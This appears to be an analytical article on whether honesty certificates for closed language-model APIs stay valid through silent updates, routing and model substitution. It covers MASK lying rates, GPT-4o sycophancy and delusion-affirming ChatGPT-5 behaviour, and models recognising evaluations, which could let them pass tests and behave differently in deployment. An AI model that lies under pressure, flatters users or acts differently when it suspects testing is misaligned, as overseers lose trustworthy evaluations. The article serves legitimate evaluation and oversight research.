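# Silent model updates and model substitution behind closed APIs: how long an honesty certificate can stay valid

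## What an honesty certificate for a closed model claims

A closed language model stays on its developer's servers, and customers buy access only to its answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their most capable models this way. A hospital or law firm that relies on such a model may want assurance from someone other than the seller that the model will not lie. An independent tester could ask the model many questions, count the dishonest answers and publish an upper bound on how often they occur. Such a statement, based only on the model's outputs, is a *behavioural honesty certificate*.

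No standard certificate of this kind exists. Developers publish honesty scores for their own models and research groups keep rankings, but nobody has settled which questions a certifier should ask, what rate of dishonesty is low enough, or how long a result should stay valid. Better questions would not guarantee that customers get the system that was tested. After the test, the provider can change the model under the same name, change how it runs the model, or answer some requests with a different model, and the customer may have no way of noticing.

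### Access through an API

A language model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. To produce an answer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, uses them to pick one token at random, and adds it to the text. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

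This random draw is *sampling*, and its main setting is the *temperature*. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, in which a token with score zᵢ has probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) at temperature T. If a model's only possible next tokens are "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 0, it answers "no" about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and under 2% of the time at 0.5, with the same weights. So a tester's measurement of how often a model says something false depends on the sampling settings as well as the weights.

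Customers reach the model through an application programming interface (API). Their program sends a request and a model name to an address and receives text back. The address and the name make up the *endpoint*. For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, developers send the name claude-opus-5-5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Some model names are *aliases*, which the provider can point at a newer version without the customer changing anything. Others are *snapshots*, usually with a date in the name, which the provider says will always serve the same version. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators who assess a model once assume the API will keep serving it, but that users have no practical way to check whether it does.

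The *serving stack* sits between the weights and the customer. It consists of the hardware, the numerical precision of the calculations, the sampling settings, the system prompt (instructions the provider places before the customer's text), the filters, and the rules that route a request to one model or another. A provider can use different stacks to make two products from the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version on general sale, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos, for vetted users, has looser ones.

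In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe an outside tester who can send queries and read the text that comes back, sometimes with a few log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens), but who cannot see the weights or the machines. When they compared eleven providers in March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each step, while Anthropic and three others returned none. Chauvin and colleagues found log probabilities at 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Several providers have also restricted a feature of their APIs after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full set of scores.

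### Honesty as tests measure it

An honesty test has to exclude false statements that a model makes because it has its facts wrong. The best-known attempt is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Accuracy is measured separately, by whether the belief fits the facts. For example, a model is lying if it correctly gives the 2020 US poverty rate as 11.4% when asked neutrally, then writes in a press release that the rate was under 5%. A model that believes a wrong figure and gives it consistently is inaccurate but honest.

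MASK defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive, which leaves open whether a language model believes anything in the human sense. Each of the roughly 1,500 examples pairs neutral questions about a fact with a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation that gives the model a reason to misstate that fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of situation, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, to invent statistics, and to keep up a falsehood the model produced earlier. The tester asks the neutral question three times and, if the fact is a yes-or-no matter, adds two indirect questions. A second language model, the judge, reads each reply and extracts its claim. An ordinary program then compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

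An honesty certificate based on this scoring would not penalize a model for evasive replies or for cases where it shows no stable belief, because neither counts as a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples in the original study, the lowest rate among the ten models listed, which gives it an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model in that study was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so more than a quarter of Claude's replies were neither lies nor honest statements. The test also ignores omissions. A model could therefore get a perfect score by evading every awkward question or leaving out anything inconvenient.

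The benchmark behind those 2025 scores is still in use. Anthropic publishes a "system card", a document of test results, with each model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes MASK results on 904 prompts from the public part of the set. Opus 5 lied slightly more often than two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, and less often than the others in the comparison. The card gives the rates only in a chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of an earlier card, gives Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 95.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 a rate of 90.3%. With 904 prompts, a rate near 95% is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way. Public test questions may also end up in a developer's training data, by accident or otherwise, so Scale Labs' *MASK* page ranks models on 500 private examples.

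### The statement and its arithmetic

An honesty certificate covers a population of questions, Q, with a rule for drawing from it at random. It states with confidence 1 − a that the system the provider served on the test date, t₀, gives dishonest answers to questions drawn from Q at a rate of at most e. This rate is an average over both the choice of question and the random sampling of the answer. The confidence level describes the testing procedure, meaning that a tester who issues many such certificates will set the bound too low in at most a fraction a of them.

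Suppose the tester draws 300 questions independently, sends each one once, and finds no dishonest answer. If the true rate were p, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 test answers is dishonest, the tester can certify with 95% confidence that the rate of dishonest answers is at most about 1%. (Statisticians use the shortcut 3/n, where n is the number of answers, which gives the same bound.) One dishonest answer among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To certify a rate of at most 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 answers with none dishonest.

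The number can't be interpreted without knowing Q, the distribution of test prompts. A model with Mythos Preview's score contradicts its own belief on 4.6% of MASK prompts, so on 300 such prompts it would lie about 14 times and have almost no chance of not lying at all. The same model might well answer 300 everyday questions about tax forms without lying. A certifier who wants a low figure can get one by choosing prompts that are unlikely to elicit lies.

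The calculation also assumes that the 300 tests are independent, which is easy to get wrong. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the unit of evidence, because answers to paraphrases tend to be correlated. If the 300 prompts were 50 questions, each worded six ways, and the model handled all six alike, a clean run would support a bound of only 5.8%.

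A certificate also depends on the judge's accuracy. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found that the automated pipeline agreed with them 86.4% of the time. If a judge catches only 80% of lies, a run of 300 tests in which it catches none bounds the rate of *caught* lies at 1% and the true rate at about 1.25%. Kaplan points out that a judge's constant biases largely cancel when the tester compares a model before and after a change. Those biases remain in a certificate, which makes a claim about the rate of lying itself.

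### Carrying the result to a later customer

The claims so far cover only the system that answered the tester on the day of the test. The customer wants to know about a different system, the one that will answer next month's requests. Suppose that, on average over questions from Q, the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of answers differ by at most δ. Then the later rate of dishonest answers is at most e + δ. This bound is not much help. An update that only changes the model's phrasing can push δ close to 1 without affecting its honesty, and a δ of 2%, which would be hard to notice in the text, could raise a bound of 1% to 3%. In practice the certifier has to assume that the later system is the same one, and that assumption has four parts.

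The certificate requires the served model to have the same weights as the tested one. With a snapshot name, the provider promises that the weights will stay the same, but it makes no such promise for an alias. The weights can also change between testing and public release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release checkpoint of Opus 5, and Anthropic reproduces its findings in the system card for the finished model. The differences between the two may be trivial, but the institute's figures describe only the checkpoint.

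The serving stack must also match the one that was tested. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its chat site than through the API with no system prompt, because the site's system prompt contains safety instructions. There is no obvious reason why honesty would not be affected too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production, so those results describe a system that customers do not use. Customers can also change the certified conditions themselves, for example by adjusting how much reasoning Opus 5.5 does before it answers. Kaplan argues that this setting is part of what any behavioural test measures, so a certificate would have to list it.

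The provider must route test questions the same way as customer requests. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who sends a share of requests to the named model and the rest to a cheaper one. If the provider does this at random, the tester's questions are split in the same way and the certificate covers the mixture. It may not cover what customers receive if the routing depends on who is asking or what they ask. For example, a provider could recognise well-known test questions, answer those with the genuine model, and use the cheaper one for everybody else. Suppose the certified model lies in 1% of answers, and 5% of customer requests go to a substitute that lies in 20% of them. The customers' rate is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%, but a tester whose questions never reached the substitute would still report 1%.

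Selective routing can be legitimate. Opus 5 comes with classifiers that can route a request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and when Anthropic ran its behavioural audit on the full system, several scores were worse than for Opus 5 alone. Anthropic still judges the full system safer, because the older model can do less damage. But the audit of Opus 5 alone did not test the system customers use.

Finally, the customer's questions must resemble those in Q. MASK leaves out opinions, role-play and anything where the truth is in dispute, so a certificate based on it would not cover them. A more awkward problem is that test questions may be recognisable as tests, which is why Ren and colleagues avoided prompts full of names like "ABC Company". Models have since become good at telling the difference. When the UK institute showed Opus 5 real usage data beside synthetic reproductions of it and asked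 which was which, the model was right 95% of the time. The institute concluded that it could not be confident that good performance on its tests represents behaviour in deployment. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of a later Anthropic model, voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Suspicion does not prove that a model answers differently, and Opus 5 voiced less of it than its predecessors. Still, I would expect a provider's good faith to help least with this assumption, because it can fail even when the weights, the stack and the routing are all unchanged.

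Testers can also look for evidence of honesty inside a model. Anthropic did this with Opus 5, using a tool that translates the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text) into short descriptions. The readings indicated that when the model invented facts, it internally represented them as invented. This is close to what an honesty tester wants to know, and output tests cannot show it directly. But the activations came from an earlier training snapshot, not the released model. A certificate based on internals applies to the weights the tester read, so the customer still needs proof that the endpoint runs those weights, such as attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware about what it has loaded. Even with that proof, system prompts, filters and routing would remain open questions. Kaplan also notes that outside evaluators of closed models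 do not have this kind of access.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

One remedy is to repeat the test later and compare the results. They will differ slightly even if nobody has changed the model, because a model gives different answers to the same request.

Sampling is the main cause, and the tester can reduce it by setting the temperature to zero where the API allows, so that the software always picks the most likely token. The answers can still vary because computers round their intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. A provider's processors handle many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order can depend on what else is in the batch. Chauvin and colleagues add that successive requests often go to different processors. They sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August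 2025, and the log probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages throughout. Fluctuations of this size usually change nothing visible, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one is picked and therefore the rest of the answer.

Kaplan deals with this by running a null test, which measures how far apart two independent samples from the same model are. A later difference counts as a change only if it is larger than that. He cites earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked again.

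The noise in a certificate's test results is considerable because dishonest answers are rare. If a system's true rate of dishonest answers is 0.5% and never changes, a test of 300 questions will find none about 22% of the time and three or more about 19% of the time. A tester who found none in January and three in June would therefore have no good evidence that the system had changed. After finding none in the first test, the tester would need to find at least five in the second to report a change while keeping the false-alarm rate, the chance of flagging an unchanged system, below 5%.

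## One model name, different behaviour: GPT-4, GPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

Researchers and customers have found changes behind a model name, some of them far too large to be noise. What the provider had promised also differed between cases, and this matters to a certifier as much as the size of the change.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March to June 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI's API offered two dated versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4, one from March and one from June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to all of them. They set the temperature to 0.1, which removes most of the randomness, and left the system prompt at its default. GPT-4's results on the eight tasks moved in both directions:

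| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions | direct answers | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Questions needing several look-ups | exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Short programming problems | code that runs as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
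| US medical licensing exam | correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles | exact matches | about 25% | 27.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on the prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

GPT-4's June score of 51.1% on the prime-number test is almost no evidence of whether it could still work out if a number was prime. The test had 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In March GPT-4 did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the steps and answered only "No" almost every time, so the average fell to about four characters. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, and calling all of them composite would have scored 50%.

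Critics can therefore object that the test detected a change in how the model answers rather than a lost ability, and the study's own data support them. When Chen and colleagues asked for an answer without any steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the March version's lead came from writing out its working. The results for happy numbers also support the objection. (A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits.) Without the steps, the June version scored 32.0% and the March version 27.0%. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. Chen and colleagues add that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reported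 similar findings about the prime-number answers.

This objection is a good defence of GPT-4's abilities, but it doesn't show that an honesty certificate is still valid, because a rate of dishonest answers depends on how a model answers. Under MASK's scoring, an evasive reply does not count as a lie. Suppose a model lies on 10% of a certifier's questions and engages with 97.6% of them, the share of survey questions GPT-4 answered in March. If an update cuts its engagement to 22.1%, and it lies just as often when it does engage, its measured rate of lying falls to 2.3%. The certifier would record a large gain in honesty, although the model had only become more reluctant to answer. The opposite update would more than quadruple the measured rate. GPT-3.5 became more forthcoming on one task, giving direct answers to 8% of the sensitive questions in June, up from 2% in March.

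A change in how a model responds can also distort MASK's measure of belief, which is based on answers to neutral questions. On the prime numbers, the March version of GPT-4 must have given different verdicts with and without step-by-step reasoning on at least 24.4% of the questions, since its accuracy differed by that much. If an update led a model to answer neutral questions in one word but reason through longer requests, the scoring program could find contradictions unrelated to deception.

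Average scores also hide some changes in individual answers. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. The average rate of dishonest answers could likewise stay within a certified bound while they became less common in one subject and more common in another. The certificate would still be correct, but a customer who asks mainly about the second subject would get more dishonest answers.

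Kaplan's figures for ordinary noise come from the opinion survey. Chen and colleagues ran its 1,506 questions twice on each version of GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of the answers changed between runs on the March version and 7.0% on the June version. Between March and June, 27% of the opinions changed. That is nearly four times the 7.0% rate, so sampling cannot account for most of the change.

OpenAI broke no promise here, because the versions were dated, both were on sale at the time of the study, and customers could choose between them. The study measures the change that an alias would have hidden. A customer whose model name pointed to the newest GPT-4 would have moved from the March version in the table to the June version on a day OpenAI chose, without changing their own code. Chen and colleagues complain that outsiders could not tell when or how OpenAI updated its models, and a certifier would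 have had the same difficulty.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter its users excessively. Many found it unusable. OpenAI rolled the update back after a week and promised to "realign the model's behavior", according to the timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026).

A week is much shorter than the likely interval between certificate renewals. A certifier who retested every 30 days, on a schedule unrelated to OpenAI's, would have had about a 23% chance (7/30) of testing during the episode. Only testing at least weekly would have guaranteed a test during it. Users found the problem much faster than that because there were many of them and the flattery was obvious. They would be less likely to notice a model that had started to misstate facts, because they would already have to know the facts.

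Even a MASK test run that week might have found nothing wrong, because MASK excludes opinions and most flattery is opinion. A model that calls a mediocre business plan brilliant has not contradicted a belief about any checkable fact, so the test would detect the change only if the flattery extended to factual claims. An honesty certificate could have stayed accurate all week while customers were getting answers that most people would call insincere. This is a reason to show customers which kinds of question a certificate covers.

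The rollback complicates the idea of an expiry date, because it could have made a certificate from before the update accurate again. This happened only if OpenAI restored exactly the earlier weights and serving stack. An outsider can't tell from an announcement whether it did, and would have to test again or compare the endpoint's answers with stored ones.

GPT-4o still flattered users after the rollback. Kirgis and colleagues later tested it in the ChatGPT interface. Human graders weighted each instance of flattery from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong) and added up the weights for each reply. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 per reply, compared with 0.78 for ChatGPT-5.

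### ChatGPT-5, August and October 2025

The same study compares the behaviour of gpt-5-chat-latest, a single API name, at two points two months apart. Kirgis and colleagues took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by Samuel Paech, on topics such as vaccine conspiracies, signs of mania and half-formed scientific theories. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusion, and each conversation ran for 20 turns. Graders marked four kinds of good behaviour, including disputing a false claim and suggesting outside help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery and treating a delusion as true. The study has 56 conversations, 14 for each pairing of a model (GPT-4o or ChatGPT-5) with a way of reaching it (the API or the ChatGPT interface).

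For August, the researchers used Paech's original results, from shortly after the launch of GPT-5, and kept only the 14 openings they had used themselves. They made their own API runs in early October. In August, ChatGPT-5's bad behaviours outnumbered its good ones by roughly ten to one. In October the good outnumbered the bad, by a margin that Kirgis and colleagues describe as similar. Their table of average scores shows a smaller margin, 5.05 to 1.95, or about 2.6 to 1. The discrepancy may arise because the study's main results average the scores of two human graders, while the comparison between months uses grades from a date-stamped version of GPT-5.

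The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The study's standard errors give 95% intervals for October of about 3.5 to 6.6 for good behaviour and 0.7 to 3.2 for bad. The intervals are wide, as expected with 14 conversations, but they don't overlap, and an unchanged model is very unlikely to have produced a ten-to-one ratio in the other direction.

Differences between the two teams' procedures are harder to rule out. Spiral-Bench used each model provider's own API, while Kirgis and colleagues used OpenRouter, so default settings may have differed. Spiral-Bench scored nine behaviours and the later study eight. Kimi K2, which played the user, may also have changed, since the researchers accessed it through OpenRouter too. A less suggestible user would give the chatbot fewer chances to behave badly.

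The best evidence against these explanations is that GPT-4o, which both teams also tested through the API, scored about the same in August and October. A different judge, a different simulated user or different settings should have changed its scores too. Paech also co-wrote the later study, so a misunderstanding of his procedure is less likely. But GPT-4o is an imperfect control, because its October scores were so lopsided (12.70 for bad behaviour and 0.29 for good) that a modest difference in procedure might not have shown, and ChatGPT-5 may have been more sensitive to such a difference.

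OpenAI's caution about mental health is a plausible cause of a real change. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" for that reason. An update therefore probably explains most of the reversal, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Testing the August and October versions in the same setup would settle the question, but an alias gives access only to the version it points to now.

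Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour can change dramatically although the "version" stays the same. That overstates the case for gpt-5-chat-latest, because OpenAI's documentation, which they quote in an appendix, states that this name "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT". The model behind the name is therefore meant to change when ChatGPT's does. The finding is still a problem for certifiers, because customers can't tell from the name when the model has changed and can't stay on the old one.

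The study did not measure lying. A model that encourages a delusion may have no stable belief about whether it is true, in which case MASK would not score the model as dishonest. But a trusting user who wants a theory confirmed exerts much the same pressure as MASK's prompts. If a model's response to such a user can reverse in two months, it would be unwise to assume that its honesty under pressure stays the same for longer. Here the model improved, so an August certificate would have been too harsh by October. The provider would have good reason to complain, as a customer would if a certificate had become too lenient.

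The study also found that GPT-4o behaved differently through the API and in ChatGPT. Its score for bad behaviour was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the chat interface, where it referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. Kirgis and colleagues assume that the underlying model was the same in both, because OpenAI's documentation presents the API names as a way to evaluate the chat models. System prompts, filters, tools or further training could explain the gap. A certificate based on API tests would not have accurately described how GPT-4o behaved in ChatGPT.

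### DeepSeek V4 Pro, September 2026

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, sells access to its models and also publishes their weights. On 10 September 2026, it announced a new model, V4.1 Flash, and said it would phase out V4 Pro (DeepSeek, 2026). From 04:00 UTC on 14 September, every request for deepseek-v4-pro would go to V4.1 Flash, at Flash's lower price, until a future V4.1 Pro was ready. TechNode (2026) reported the same plan from a notice to API customers. DeepSeek called the date a postponement in an email posted to a forum (lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*), so its original plan had given customers even less than four days' notice.

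The redirection never took effect. On 11 September DeepSeek announced that it would keep serving V4 Pro after the deadline in response to user demand, with billing unchanged. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) reported the announcement in *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026). A guide from the cloud company Yotta Labs, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), quotes the same decision from DeepSeek's API documentation and adds that DeepSeek has not said how long V4 Pro will remain available.

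If the plan had gone ahead, it would have been a publicly announced model substitution. The two models have different architectures, and V4 Pro is much larger, with 1.6 trillion parameters (weights) to V4.1 Flash's 552 billion. In the email, DeepSeek claimed that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro "across all key metrics". The company's own benchmark scores, as listed by Yotta Labs, are more mixed. V4.1 Flash solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, against 62.7% for V4 Pro, but it scored 36.8 against 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of knowledge and reasoning. None of the benchmarks in that comparison measures honesty, so the scores would not have helped a customer decide whether a certificate for V4 Pro could carry over to V4.1 Flash.

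Customers objected to the timetable as much as to the new model. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), written the day before the reversal, cites developers on the forum Hacker News. One, who runs education software, said that each upgrade changes how closely the system follows its safety instructions and forces a new review of its content. A certifier could send 300 test questions well within four days, but the customers who relied on the certificate would still have had to repeat their own checks.

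When a provider retires a model, a customer who depends on a certificate is better off if requests fail than if they are redirected to another model. An error message shows that the certified model has gone, while a redirected request returns a normal-looking answer from a model that the certifier never tested. The AI Downside considers redirection gentler than the usual practice of letting requests fail, which is right for a customer whose main concern is keeping a service running. In DeepSeek's case, the bill would have revealed the redirection, since at peak times the company charges 27 yuan per million output tokens for V4 Pro and 8 yuan for V4.1 Flash, according to IT之家. But a certifier can't count on a price change, because a provider has no obligation to pass on its savings.

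DeepSeek gave V4 Pro a reprieve but carried out a similar redirection for a cheaper model, V4 Flash. It retired V4 Flash on 10 September, and requests that still use the name deepseek-v4-flash go to V4.1 Flash "temporarily", for compatibility. On 17 October, it also replaced the model behind the new name, deepseek-flash, with an updated version, V4.1-Flash-1017, keeping the name and price unchanged, according to Yotta Labs. DeepSeek announced the update, and Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* covered it. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 36.8 to 42.6. The company attributes the gains to further reinforcement learning and reports that the new version gives shorter answers. Given the experience with GPT-4 in 2023, a certifier should treat a change in answer length as a reason to test again, even if every published score has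 gone up.

These dates roughly show how long a certificate for DeepSeek's cheaper model could have lasted. The last version of V4 Flash came out on 31 July, and V4.1 Flash replaced it 41 days later. V4.1 Flash then lasted 37 days under its own name. A certificate issued on the first day of either version would have been out of date within six weeks, and one issued halfway through would have lasted about three weeks.

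V4 Pro had also changed under its own name not long before. Weights for an earlier V4 Pro had been public since April. When DeepSeek (2026) launched the general release in August, it told API customers that "model names remain unchanged". The programmer Simon Willison had already noticed the new version in the API. His post *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026), dated 12 August, linked to a gateway's listing because he could find no obvious announcement from DeepSeek. The new version was available before a careful observer could find any announcement of it, though the gap may have been no more than a few hours and a difference in time zones.

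### What a model name commits a provider to

A customer who wants to keep the model that a certifier tested should first check whether its name is tied to a fixed version. OpenAI's wording commits it to keeping gpt-5-chat-latest in step with ChatGPT, so a certificate for that name covers only the snapshot ChatGPT was using on the test date. DeepSeek's undated name, deepseek-flash, works the same way in practice, since the model behind it changed after five weeks. A certifier who tests either one should record the underlying version, if the provider discloses it, and state that the result does not extend to the next version.

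Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias, because they wanted the model that the public was using, but graded the conversations with a dated version, gpt-5-08-07-2025. If they had also used an alias for the judge, the grading standard might have changed between August and October along with the tested model. A certifier also needs a dated judge, because a new judge can raise or lower the measured rate of dishonesty even when the certified model hasn't changed.

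A dated model name protects a customer only until the provider retires that version. After that, whoever runs the endpoint decides what happens to requests. In a notice about retiring DeepSeek V4 Flash, the hosting service CloudBase (2026) told customers to change the model name in their code before 27 September. It would automatically switch anyone who had not to the 31 July version and bill them for it. DeepSeek's own API was by then sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash. Two customers who had left their code unchanged could therefore get different models depending on which company hosted the endpoint, so a certificate needs to name the host as well as the model.

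The weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro are public, which gave DeepSeek's customers a protection that OpenAI's customers do not have with GPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. Anyone with enough hardware can keep running V4 Pro after the API drops it, or compare the endpoint's answers with those of their own copy. Only the provider can supply such a copy of a closed model. The customer has to trust that a snapshot name still points to the version that was tested, or find a way to check from outside, as Chauvin and colleagues did by querying endpoints every hour.

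## Hourly monitoring of 189 API endpoints

A certifier that reran a 300-question honesty test every hour to watch for changes would have to ask each endpoint 7,200 questions a day. Cheaper benchmarks are also hard to keep running. Jacob Phillips's DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. Their method, *log probability tracking*, needs only one token of output per request.

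### Log probability tracking

The tester sends the letter "x" and asks for a single token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens (the number depends on the provider). Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and many other modifications alter all of a model's weights, so they usually shift the probabilities that follow any prompt, even one like "x" that has nothing to do with honesty or any other behaviour.

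An unchanged model's log probabilities also fluctuate, as GPT-4.1's did, so the tester has to compare averages. The tester collects a set of replies from each of two periods and averages every token's log probability within each set. Sometimes a token drops out of the list in one reply. The tester then fills in the lowest value on that list, since the missing value can't be higher. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets:

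S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's average log probabilities in the first and second set.

For example, suppose a tester sends "x" four times on Monday and four times on Tuesday, and three tokens appear in the replies. (These numbers are invented.)

| Token | Monday average | Tuesday average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
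| "X" | −0.50 | −0.62 | 0.12 |
| "It" | −1.80 | −1.65 | 0.15 |
| "The" | −3.10 | −3.22 | 0.12 |

S is the average of the last column, 0.13. To check whether noise could explain it, the tester runs a *permutation test*, which pools the eight replies, splits them into two groups of four in a different way, and calculates S again. If nothing changed overnight, the real split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of all splits that give an S at least as large as the real one. Eight replies can form two groups of four in 70 ways. If Monday's and Tuesday's readings don't overlap for any token, only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 0.13, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. A tester who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% would report a change. With ten replies on each side there are 184,756 splits, so a computer tries a random sample of them.

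### Accuracy on models with known changes

Outsiders rarely know when a commercial endpoint has changed, so Chauvin and colleagues first tested the method on models they had altered themselves. Their benchmark, TinyChange, makes 58 variants of any model with public weights. Some variants are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one real GPT-4 conversation per step. Others have some weights removed (*pruning*) or random noise added to every weight. They applied TinyChange to five small models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed their test requests with other traffic to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

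They compared log probability tracking with two methods that use only the text of a model's answers. The first compares scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. The second, model equality testing, compares the distributions of longer answers to 25 prompts.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
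| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a test separates changed models from unchanged ones. If a tester compares the original model once with a variant and once with itself, the AUC is the probability that the first comparison gives the larger statistic. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. A certifier can't get a false-alarm rate from the AUC, because that rate depends on the threshold the tester sets for reporting a change.

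The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the algebra questions may be nearly as accurate overall, but they cost more than 2,000 times as much. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt each hour. At that rate, a test that compares two sets of ten replies takes 20 hours.

Log probability tracking has a clearer advantage in detecting small changes. On pruned models, model equality testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were removed, and the algebra questions reached it only when one in 16 was removed. Log probability tracking reached it with one in 1,024 removed, the smallest fraction in the benchmark.

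All three methods had trouble with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on that can adjust them in only a few directions. The resulting updates are much smaller than those from ordinary fine-tuning. In the smallest of the five models, one ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to match one ordinary step.

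The benchmark may exaggerate this problem. Chauvin and colleagues used the same learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) for both kinds of fine-tuning, whereas developers usually choose a much higher one for LoRA. Real LoRA updates are therefore probably easier to detect than the ones in TinyChange. A certifier still shouldn't treat an undetected update as harmless, because how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes.

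### Suspected changes at ten providers

In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers. They tracked some endpoints for only part of that period, and the tracking time across all endpoints adds up to 42.8 years.

Hourly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, so the researchers used a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared two adjacent sets of 24 replies, and they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so the 0.13 in the invented example would have been far below the threshold. The rule flagged 37 changes on 29 endpoints.

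| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
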